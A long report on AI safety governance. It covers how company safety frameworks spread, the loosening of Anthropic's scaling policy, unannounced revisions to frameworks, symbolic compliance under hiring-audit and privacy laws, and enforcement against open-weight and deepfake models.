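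It is hard to learn from history how large the critical mass must be, because past events can't be rerun. Centola and colleagues, in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), tested this in online groups of about 20 to 30 people. Pairs of players earned money if they gave the same name to a picture, and each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who were told to stick to a different name. The rest of the group usually switched to the new name when these people made up about a quarter of the group, but generally didn't when they made up a smaller share.

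The naming experiment's tipping point of a quarter may not apply to AI companies, where it would mean only three companies out of twelve. The players had no reason to prefer the old name and lost money only when they failed to match, whereas a developer that delays a model to improve its safeguards may lose customers even if every rival approves. The players planted to promote the new name also never wavered, however much money they lost, and a company with competitors would find that hard to do.

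### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic's first policy, published on 19 September 2023, promised that if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would put stricter safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI published its similar Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies promised to do the same. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with frameworks by early 2026, which means at least four of the original Seoul signatories still had none by their count.

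Anthropic regards this as a success for its plan to start a "race to the top". In the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the first version with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Google DeepMind took eight months. Williams and Freund add that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The resemblance shows that later companies had read the first policy, but not that it prompted them to write their own, because a company that had already decided to write a framework would naturally start from an existing one.

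The companies also shared other influences. The evaluation group METR was promoting safety frameworks to developers in 2023. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on that effort before joining Anthropic, where he later led the rewrite of its safety policy. He recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one goal was to test practices that could later feed into regulation. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Companies that responded to METR or to a government might have adopted frameworks at about the same time even if none had cared what the others did.

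The timing of adoption around the Seoul summit counts against a simple cascade. If each company had been waiting for a certain number of others, adoption should have built up gradually, and several companies would not have needed a shared deadline. The summit looks more like a focal point, since it set out what companies should publish and when. No state could fine them for missing the date, so ordinary deterrence cannot explain why they met it, though they may have hoped that keeping the promise would prevent a stricter law. Meta published a framework in February 2025 but refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice five months later. It apparently accepted that a large developer should have a framework, but not that the Commission should supervise it under the Code.

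California's SB 53 came after most of this spread. In it, the legislature found that safety frameworks were already an industry best practice, reflecting what the leading companies had done, and made them compulsory. Karnofsky thinks AI regulation generally works this way in the present political climate, because legislators worry about slowing the industry down and find it much easier to require what developers already do than something nobody has tried. He notes that the laws require companies to have a framework but do not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

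The history supports all three explanations, but for different periods. Imitation and METR's campaign best explain the first frameworks, the Seoul promise best explains the cluster in early 2025, and SB 53 mostly wrote existing practice into law. In the ten-company example, a law that binds only companies that already have frameworks does not add any adopters. It can still prevent the most damaging event in the table, which is the first company giving up its framework. But SB 53 only requires a large developer to have a framework and follow it, so the company can still rewrite the promises it contains.

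### What the White House pledges achieved

Published frameworks are easy to count, but they are weak evidence that companies kept their promises. Seven companies originally pledged safety measures to the White House, and nine more had joined them by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what companies had promised. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside testers, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence.

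The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent across three questions. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero on this commitment.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reason not to publish details of how they protect their model weights, which could help thieves. Some of the eleven also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. A company with a low score may therefore have kept its work private, had little to do, or broken its promise. A high score may not reflect the commitments' influence either, because a company may already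 have been testing its models before it made them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months what they did to meet each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed anything.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and companies that signed early also scored higher than later signers. A norm would produce this pattern if Forum members watched one another closely. But these members are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports and the most press attention, so money and concern for reputation could also produce it. The study does show that sixteen companies publicly signed the same pledge but differed enormously in what they were willing to document.

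### The loosening of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy is a better test of how far a norm can bind a company without penalties, because the company went further than most in saying what it would do and has published its changes to the policy. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals did.

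Parts of the policy clearly affected what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of protections called ASL-3, which includes measures against the theft of model weights and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without something like the policy. The work needed many teams that had other priorities. He thinks the policy got them to cooperate mainly because everyone in the company knew that the goal was public and had the leadership's support, so any decision that endangered it met resistance. Karnofsky helped run the policy, so he is not neutral, but he also doubts whether this goal deserved so much effort.

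Anthropic also took the details of its policy seriously, up to a point. In a review of its first year under the policy, it reported a few lapses, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It responded by improving how it tracked compliance and by relaxing the testing requirement from every three months to every six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it also changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Loosening these two requirements reduced the risk that Anthropic would break its own rules.

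Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises at least the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. But it now only recommends that the industry protect model weights against the most capable state-backed thieves, and it drops the earlier language implying a pause.

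In return, Anthropic promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months assesses the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Outside experts must review a report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic cannot yet match their safeguards. Otherwise it remains free to go ahead. Anthropic once seemed to have a threshold of 0 for this costly step, but its threshold is now much closer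 to 9. If the first of the ten companies in the example made the same change, no company would start the cascade.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the world depends on all developers. A careful company that stopped alone would let the least careful set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says that tests had not shown clearly when a model became dangerous, so a pause might not have persuaded anyone else to act. It adds that governments had moved slowly and that one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. Karnofsky says the old policy also created pressure to conclude that models were less capable than they might be, because finding otherwise could have forced the company to stop. He says he felt this pressure, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

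Karnofsky also doubts that the industry faces an assurance problem. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and would never stop voluntarily, however many others did. In Granovetter's terms, these companies have a threshold of 100 per cent, the value he used for people who would not join under any circumstances. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic's example could never have brought the whole industry to pause, and giving up the promise sacrificed less than it appears. His claim is hard to check, because he does not name the companies and nobody has offered them a joint pause.

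Critics object more to the broken promise than to the new policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that announcing the change was better than abandoning the commitment when it mattered. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, some of them in deciding whether to support the company, and that the change makes future agreements between laboratories harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he had never trusted the commitment.

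Anthropic argues in its defence that the old policy always allowed for this change. Williams and Freund point to a footnote under which the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. They agree with much of Anthropic's reasoning and became more positive about version 3.0, mainly because of the new reports. But they think Anthropic let people believe its promise was firmer than it was, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything extra. Later versions did not restore the promise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, it still declines to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

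By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the long explanations and the angry replies are evidence that a norm existed. Anthropic evidently felt that it had to justify the change in public, which companies do not always do when they weaken a framework. But the norm did not prevent the change. Anthropic kept the protections it had already built without undue burden and dropped the promise that might have made it fall behind its competitors. The two-developer game predicts this outcome when the rewards for rushing are too high.

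Karnofsky expects that no leading company will slow down for long on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 do not refute him, since the company says they followed incidents rather than a limit set in its framework. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay by an early advocate of such policies, had already argued that voluntary policies could reduce risk a good deal but were no substitute for regulation.

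### Biologists after Asilomar

Molecular biologists once paused some experiments together without a law requiring it. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Nobody could have punished a laboratory for continuing, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

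The norm operated without a funding penalty for only about two years. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the Asilomar principles, and institutions that broke them could lose their NIH funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his grants. The long record of compliance after 1976 is therefore evidence of the combined effect of the norm and the penalty. Companies that took no NIH money generally followed the guidelines too, which is better evidence for the norm, although they also wanted to avoid legislation regulating them.

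The NIH later relaxed many of its restrictions because biologists had gained experience with the experiments and concluded that most were less dangerous than they had feared. Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its promises without concluding that the risks had shrunk. The request in Berg's letter was also much smaller. Laboratories everywhere were to postpone a few kinds of experiment for some months, and hardly anyone had a product to sell. A leading AI company that stops training may lose a lot of revenue to rivals that carry on.

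By 2015 leading gene-editing researchers had agreed that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until the safety questions were settled. The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui broke this norm. In November 2018 he announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and he defended the experiment as a way to protect children from HIV. Scientists around the world, including more than a hundred in China, condemned it, and his university dismissed him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

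The swift and broad condemnation leaves little doubt that the norm was real. It still failed to prevent the experiment, partly because He worked in secret and partly because the several American scientists who knew of his plans did not raise a public alarm in time, though some had urged him to stop. His prison sentence also makes it hard to tell whether disapproval or fear of the state has done more to discourage imitators since. Safety norms at AI companies similarly depend on colleagues speaking up, because outsiders can rarely see when an evaluation has been skipped. If an engineer objects only in private, rival companies and the public may not find out until after the model is released.

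## Compliance on paper

A developer can publish a safety framework, name a committee to oversee it and go on testing its models as before. Fear of penalties and norms can both lead to this symbolic compliance, because regulators and peers may see little more than the documents.

### How documents replace conduct

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations set up many offices, plans and procedures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. These procedures often get in the way of daily work, so organisations display them, let staff work in whatever way they find practical and avoid looking closely at the difference. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It doesn't require anyone to lie, because managers may sincerely believe that a new office is doing its job.

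Lauren Edelman, who studied employment law, showed how legislation can encourage decoupling. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, which showed good intentions but left managers largely free to hire and promote as before. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such structures as signs of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers shaped much of what the law came to mean.

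AI developers invented the safety framework, and California's SB 53 then made it compulsory but let each company set its own standards. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", because it does not require an independent auditor to check them. No court has yet had to decide whether a framework is good enough, so judges have not had the chance to defer to one.

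AB 2013, the Californian law that requires developers to describe their training data, is an early example of how companies respond to a vague duty. Shen and colleagues traced the bill's history and found that legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" after objections to the bill. OpenAI then posted a short, general statement, and Google posted one that covered everything from its search engine to YouTube. Both statements may well satisfy the law. Anthropic gave more detail and tried to address every item on the law's list, while xAI sued to block the law. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the published summaries is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. Fear of a penalty gives a company little reason to exceed so low a standard, so deterrence probably doesn't explain why Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google.

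### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

Outsiders can at least check whether a company tells readers when it changes its promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, did this for the twelve developers that had published safety frameworks. The collection holds 43 framework versions, including files that companies had replaced without giving them a new version number. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from the seven developers that had revised their frameworks under a new label, and coded 710 commitments.

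In this study, a commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, in words ranging from "must" to "may". A change to it is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result. For each material change, Zhu read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Zhu classed a change as silent if the account did not mention it, and as partly announced if the account named the general subject without saying what had happened to it. The strict measure counts partly announced changes as silent, unlike the lenient measure.

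One version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating", for example doubling, compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version compared progress only with "historical rates" and gave no number. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but did not say that it had removed the number from this one. The change therefore counts as unannounced only under the strict measure, which requires a company to disclose the specific change.

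Companies had published explanations for eight of the twelve revisions. xAI had published none for its four, so the rates below exclude it.

| Type of change | Number | Silent, strict measure | Silent, lenient measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Commitment strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| New commitment | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All material changes | 392 | 64% | 30% |

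Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. OpenAI, for example, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The next version reduced this to a clause on outside evaluation that left the decision to OpenAI, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change.

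The 75 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. With these included, slightly under half of all material changes were weakenings. When a company replaces an old promise with a different one, the study may record both a removal and an addition. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75 per cent figure falls to 70 per cent.

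The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is 18 percentage points on the strict measure, more than chance would easily produce, but only three points on the lenient measure, which could well be chance. Companies therefore seem to mention the subject of a weakened promise about as often as that of a strengthened one, but to say less clearly how the promise changed. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, since an organisation that wants to look responsible will describe what it adds more clearly than what it loosens. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The staff who write a changelog may simply be proudest of the new parts.

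SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a list of every change, so a paragraph about general themes can be enough. On the strict measure, 60 per cent of changes were silent in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in the five after it. Zhu draws no conclusion about cause from so few revisions. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also heavily influences the later figure, since it accounts for 86 of the 239 changes, 58 of them silent on the strict measure. Anthropic explained this revision, its largest, in prose, although it has published marked-up copies of five others that show every edit. Zhu proposes that the law should require a list of every material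 change and its direction.

The coding is another weakness. Versions of Anthropic's Claude did much of it, Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputes, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. On the same sample, they put the strict rate at 52 and 55 per cent, compared with Zhu's 58. The result is therefore roughly the same size with a different coder, although all the models were versions of Claude. Anthropic is also one of the companies studied, though the findings are hardly favourable to it.

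The study also measures promises, which can change without any change in conduct. A company may delete a promise it never kept, or keep doing something it no longer promises to do, so silent changes do not prove that testing got worse. They do make symbolic compliance easier, because an auditor who reads only the latest version will judge the company by the weakened promise.

### One document for the law and another for the company

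Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law's requirement to justify changes may never have applied to version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. This makes the before-and-after comparison a weaker test of the law.

OpenAI adopted the same arrangement on 28 May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California's law and the EU's Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that the older framework includes practices the law does not require.

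The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the split matters. The Midas Project based its accusation on the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI now names the Governance Framework as the document that California requires. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety mitigations and says it "may" seek advice from outside experts. A watchdog would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken either promise. The document's firmer parts define three capability levels each for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons and for loss of control, and rule out deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed the levels OpenAI decides are acceptable.

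The case for the two-document practice is that a company can experiment with an ambitious voluntary policy without risking a penalty each time it falls short, while the compliance document keeps it from dropping below a legal minimum. Preventing such a drop was part of Anthropic's case for SB 53. The law can also add subjects that a company would have left out. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, but its Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, which signatories of the EU's Code must assess. European rules have so far put the subject back into a document without producing a threshold, since OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and sets no levels for it.

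A minimum standard is less useful if the company can lower it. Anthropic's legal compliance framework followed its voluntary policy: Anthropic revised the framework's risk levels on 2 March 2026, six days after it loosened the policy, and in July it changed a threshold to match a newer version of the policy. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the framework from the site that hosted them, so outsiders can't tell whether the risk levels became stricter or looser.

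A legal minimum can also weaken a voluntary promise. Microsoft used to review its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, the interval in the EU's Code, saying it was adjusting the timing "to align with regulatory obligations". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy dropped its promises about security audits. Anthropic's compliance framework has a shorter, less demanding passage on testing and independent review, but the Attorney General can enforce it.

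The law probably did not cause most of this loosening. In revisions before 2026, 78 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72 per cent in later revisions. Anthropic's main reason for loosening version 3.0 was competition. But SB 53 seems to have done little to prevent companies from loosening their policies. The two-document practice helps explain why, since the duty to follow a framework applies to the document with the vaguer promises. The voluntary policy still carries some legal risk under general consumer law and SB 53's ban on false statements.

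### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's audit requirement for hiring software has been in force longer than any AI safety law. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain screening software to hire an independent auditor each year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people from each racial group and sex, then divides each rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators generally treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

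For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

It is impossible to say how many of the rest were breaking the law. The rules cover software only if it replaces human judgement or carries more weight than any other factor, and each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring. Two companies could use the same product and only one would need an audit. An employer without a published report may not use such software, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may have done an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call the absence of a report "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

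The penalties gave employers a reason to withhold unfavorable audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with poor results could help the person who brings it. The city relied on complaints to find offenders, but applicants can rarely tell whether an employer's software falls under the law. In Becker's terms, the expected penalty for hiding an audit was close to zero, less than the expected cost of publishing a bad one, so an employer responding only to deterrence would have published only favorable audits.

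The published audits largely fit this prediction. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting all the audits they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. Most reported no ratio below 0.8. But many applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the researchers showed that counting them could often lower the ratios. Some employers and auditors also replaced each old audit with the new one, so readers could not see whether the software had become fairer.

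A later audit suggests that the city missed many breaches. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and identified one breach, while the state's auditors identified at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies.

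The law did change some employers' conduct, though perhaps not as its drafters intended. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the software, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Symbolic compliance would have been easier, but these employers may have feared future enforcement or the publicity of a bad audit. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly people made decisions without the software.

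SB 53 avoids the worst of these defects. It covers developers based on their computing power and revenue, which a company cannot dispute as easily as the importance of a hiring score. But once covered, a developer has similar freedom to interpret its own vague promises. New York City's experience is also a warning for Illinois, where developers will hire their own auditors from 2028, because an auditor who works only with the figures a company supplies can produce a correct report that leaves out the problem.

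### Consent banners and transparency scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, carried much heavier penalties than New York City's law, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. It tightened the standard for consent to the use of personal data, and websites responded by adding banners. Degeling and colleagues, in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2019), found cookie notices on 62 per cent of the European sites they checked at the end of May, up from 46 per cent in January. Many of these banners offered little real choice. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 consent tools on popular British websites and found that only about 12 per cent met the minimum requirements they had drawn from European law.

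The tracking behind the banners dipped and then recovered. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018, the number had returned to its earlier level.

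The maximum fine did not change in those months, so severity cannot explain the recovery. Website owners may have expected quick, heavy enforcement and, when little came, concluded that their own risk was small. They could also see that rivals had put their trackers back. Some sites may instead have removed vendors as a precaution and restored them once they had proper consent, and a count of vendors cannot distinguish lawful tracking from unlawful. The low quality of the banners makes that explanation unlikely for most sites.

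Disclosure by AI developers has followed a similar path without a legal penalty. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers helped to start in 2023, scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects a harder test and a different group of developers, because Wan, Klyman and colleagues changed some of the questions and added new companies for the 2025 edition.

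The spread between companies is more informative than the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. This informal sanction leads companies to do a respectable minimum. The 2025 scores came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot show whether the law has raised that minimum.

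### When paper compliance becomes practice

Interviews with practitioners give a more hopeful picture. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Over that period, awareness of fairness, safety and related problems grew, and work on them became a more regular and professional part of the job. Companies also used guidelines and testing tools more. But many practitioners still lacked training, support from their organisation or tools that fitted their product.

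Companies would have little reason to make all this activity a routine part of engineers' work if it were for show. But most of the evidence comes from practitioners' own accounts. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. People who agree to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The review also covers every kind of AI, so it provides little evidence on whether the largest developers test properly for catastrophic risks.

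Deng and colleagues urge policymakers to use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to get companies to build capacity. A company that expects a law may hire and train staff before it knows exactly what the law will require. Those staff have their own careers and professional standards, and some will push for more than the documents they were hired to write. A company that hires for purely legal reasons can therefore end up with staff who hold it to a norm.

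Whether compliance offices succeed seems to depend on their authority. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did the least to increase the share of management jobs held by white women and by Black women and men. Workplaces made the broadest gains when they made a person or committee responsible for the result, and training then worked better too. Edelman saw employers use the same kinds of offices and procedures as symbols, so their form alone does not decide whether they work. Anthropic's leaders backed the preparation of its ASL-3 protections, which fits this finding.

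An outside regulator can also make a symbolic procedure work if it asks for something precise. At the start of 2022, France's data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites made it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. It acted under French cookie rules rather than the GDPR, and gave the companies three months to fix the problem before a daily penalty of €100,000 began. Google had shown cookie banners in Europe for years, but it started adding a "Reject all" button only that spring, after the regulator had specified what was missing and could check the result by opening the page.

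An AI model has no visible feature that shows whether its developer searched carefully for dangerous behaviour. To find out, a regulator would need to see test records and learn who could stop a release and whether they ever had. The most convincing public sign of real compliance would be a company holding back a finished model because of its own rules. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes close, but OpenAI was under investigation at the time, and it is not clear that the same test result would have stopped a release a year earlier.

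## Developers who release open models

A company that runs its model on its own servers can block an abusive user or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control once other people have downloaded the trained parameters. A state can still penalise the release, but the person who later misuses the model may be a stranger using a false name in another country. Fines and professional opinion influence some developers of open models much more than others.

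### Who could punish them, and whose opinion matters

Large companies that release weights, such as Meta and Google, are about as exposed to penalties and reputational damage as any other large developer. They have assets and European customers, and they care what investors and prospective staff think of them. Outsiders can test the weights directly, so a false statement about how the model behaves is easier to catch than it would be for a closed model. Access to the weights doesn't make it easier to detect that the company skipped a test before release.

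European and Californian rules can apply to foreign laboratories, but to enforce them a regulator needs something to seize or restrict. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and could lose that business. A Chinese laboratory that only uploads weights has much less to lose there, and its own government has far more power over it than foreign regulators do. Abroad, it mainly needs a good reputation among programmers, who may choose a model for its price and ability without reading its safety test results.

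Academics and small teams could not pay a fine in the millions, so raising the maximum fine barely increases their expected penalty. But they do have reputations and careers to protect. A university or funder can discipline them, reviewers can ask why a paper reports no safety tests, and most of these developers want other researchers to cite their work.

When people modify models anonymously, anyone can see the models but not who made them. A hosting site can delete the file and close the account, but the same person can open another account. These developers probably care most about the opinion of other users on their forum, who may admire what the law forbids.

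### The open-source exemption and California's thresholds

The EU's AI Act places fewer obligations on providers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or write documentation for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

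To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and must not charge for the model. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* that the licence must also grant the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A company that releases weights for research only does not qualify, so it has the same duties as the provider of a closed model.

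The exemption also ends when a model presents systemic risk. A provider whose model passes the computing threshold for systemic risk can argue that the model poses no such risk, but guidelines from the European Commission (2025) rule out the argument that safeguards make it safe enough. This matters especially for open models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove the safeguards.

The Act's reason for the exemption is that open models help research and innovation. But the exemption also weakens deterrence, because the regulator has nobody in Europe to question when a small foreign provider has no representative there.

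People who modify models mostly fall outside these duties. The guidelines treat the person who uploads a model as its provider, not the site that hosts it. But someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 9 × 10^23 operations, the threshold is 3 × 10^23, roughly a million times what fifteen minutes of training on a home computer uses. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test.

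California's SB 53 has no open-source exemption. It counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, because doing so makes the model available for others to modify or copy. Developers of open models have the full set of duties above the same computing and revenue thresholds as developers of closed models. But even a fully covered open-model developer may have little to put in an incident report, because it cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines.

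### Enforcement through intermediaries

A state that cannot find thousands of uploaders may be able to pressure the site they all use. The site has directors, a bank account and a business to protect, so it can be made to change its rules by a penalty that would not deter an anonymous user. States can put similar pressure on search engines, app stores and web hosts.

Payment processors can act faster than a regulator because they don't have to prove that a site broke the law before they stop handling its card payments. The site then loses income from all its content, including the lawful part. Processors have reason to be cautious, since one customer is rarely worth much to them compared with the trouble a scandal could cause. The drawback is that a site may remove a good deal of lawful material to keep its account.

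Developers can also try to control misuse with a licence that forbids uses such as harassment or surveillance. This turns misuse into a breach of contract or copyright. The developer still has to find the offender and pay for a lawsuit, and may gain nothing from winning it.

### Deepfake models on Civitai

The best record of how such pressure works comes from models that make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, as of December 2024. Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times. Most were small add-on files that taught an open model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux to depict one person. Some creators needed only 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised a training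 time of 15 minutes.

The researchers also examined popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. They found 2,083 that depicted identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. Some of the people depicted in the Civitai variants were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These figures are counts of tools, and nobody knows how many sexual images people made with them. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and 0.2 per cent had the tag "nude", but uploaders had a reason to be discreet because Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people on its pages. It did not clearly prohibit models that could produce such images, so an uploader could follow the rule by choosing sample pictures that were not suggestive, which is a small-scale case of symbolic compliance.

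Hugging Face had a stricter rule against content that showed people without their consent, yet it still hosted almost 200 of the models. Civitai did better when it took a rule seriously. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on either site designed to produce photorealistic images of children.

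Users tipped a total of about $1,500 for all the celebrity models, or roughly four cents a model, so money does not explain why people made them. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had uploaded only one such model, while a single user had uploaded 975. Cutting off payments could not have taken much income from the uploaders, but it could hurt Civitai, which sold memberships and the credits that users spent on making images.

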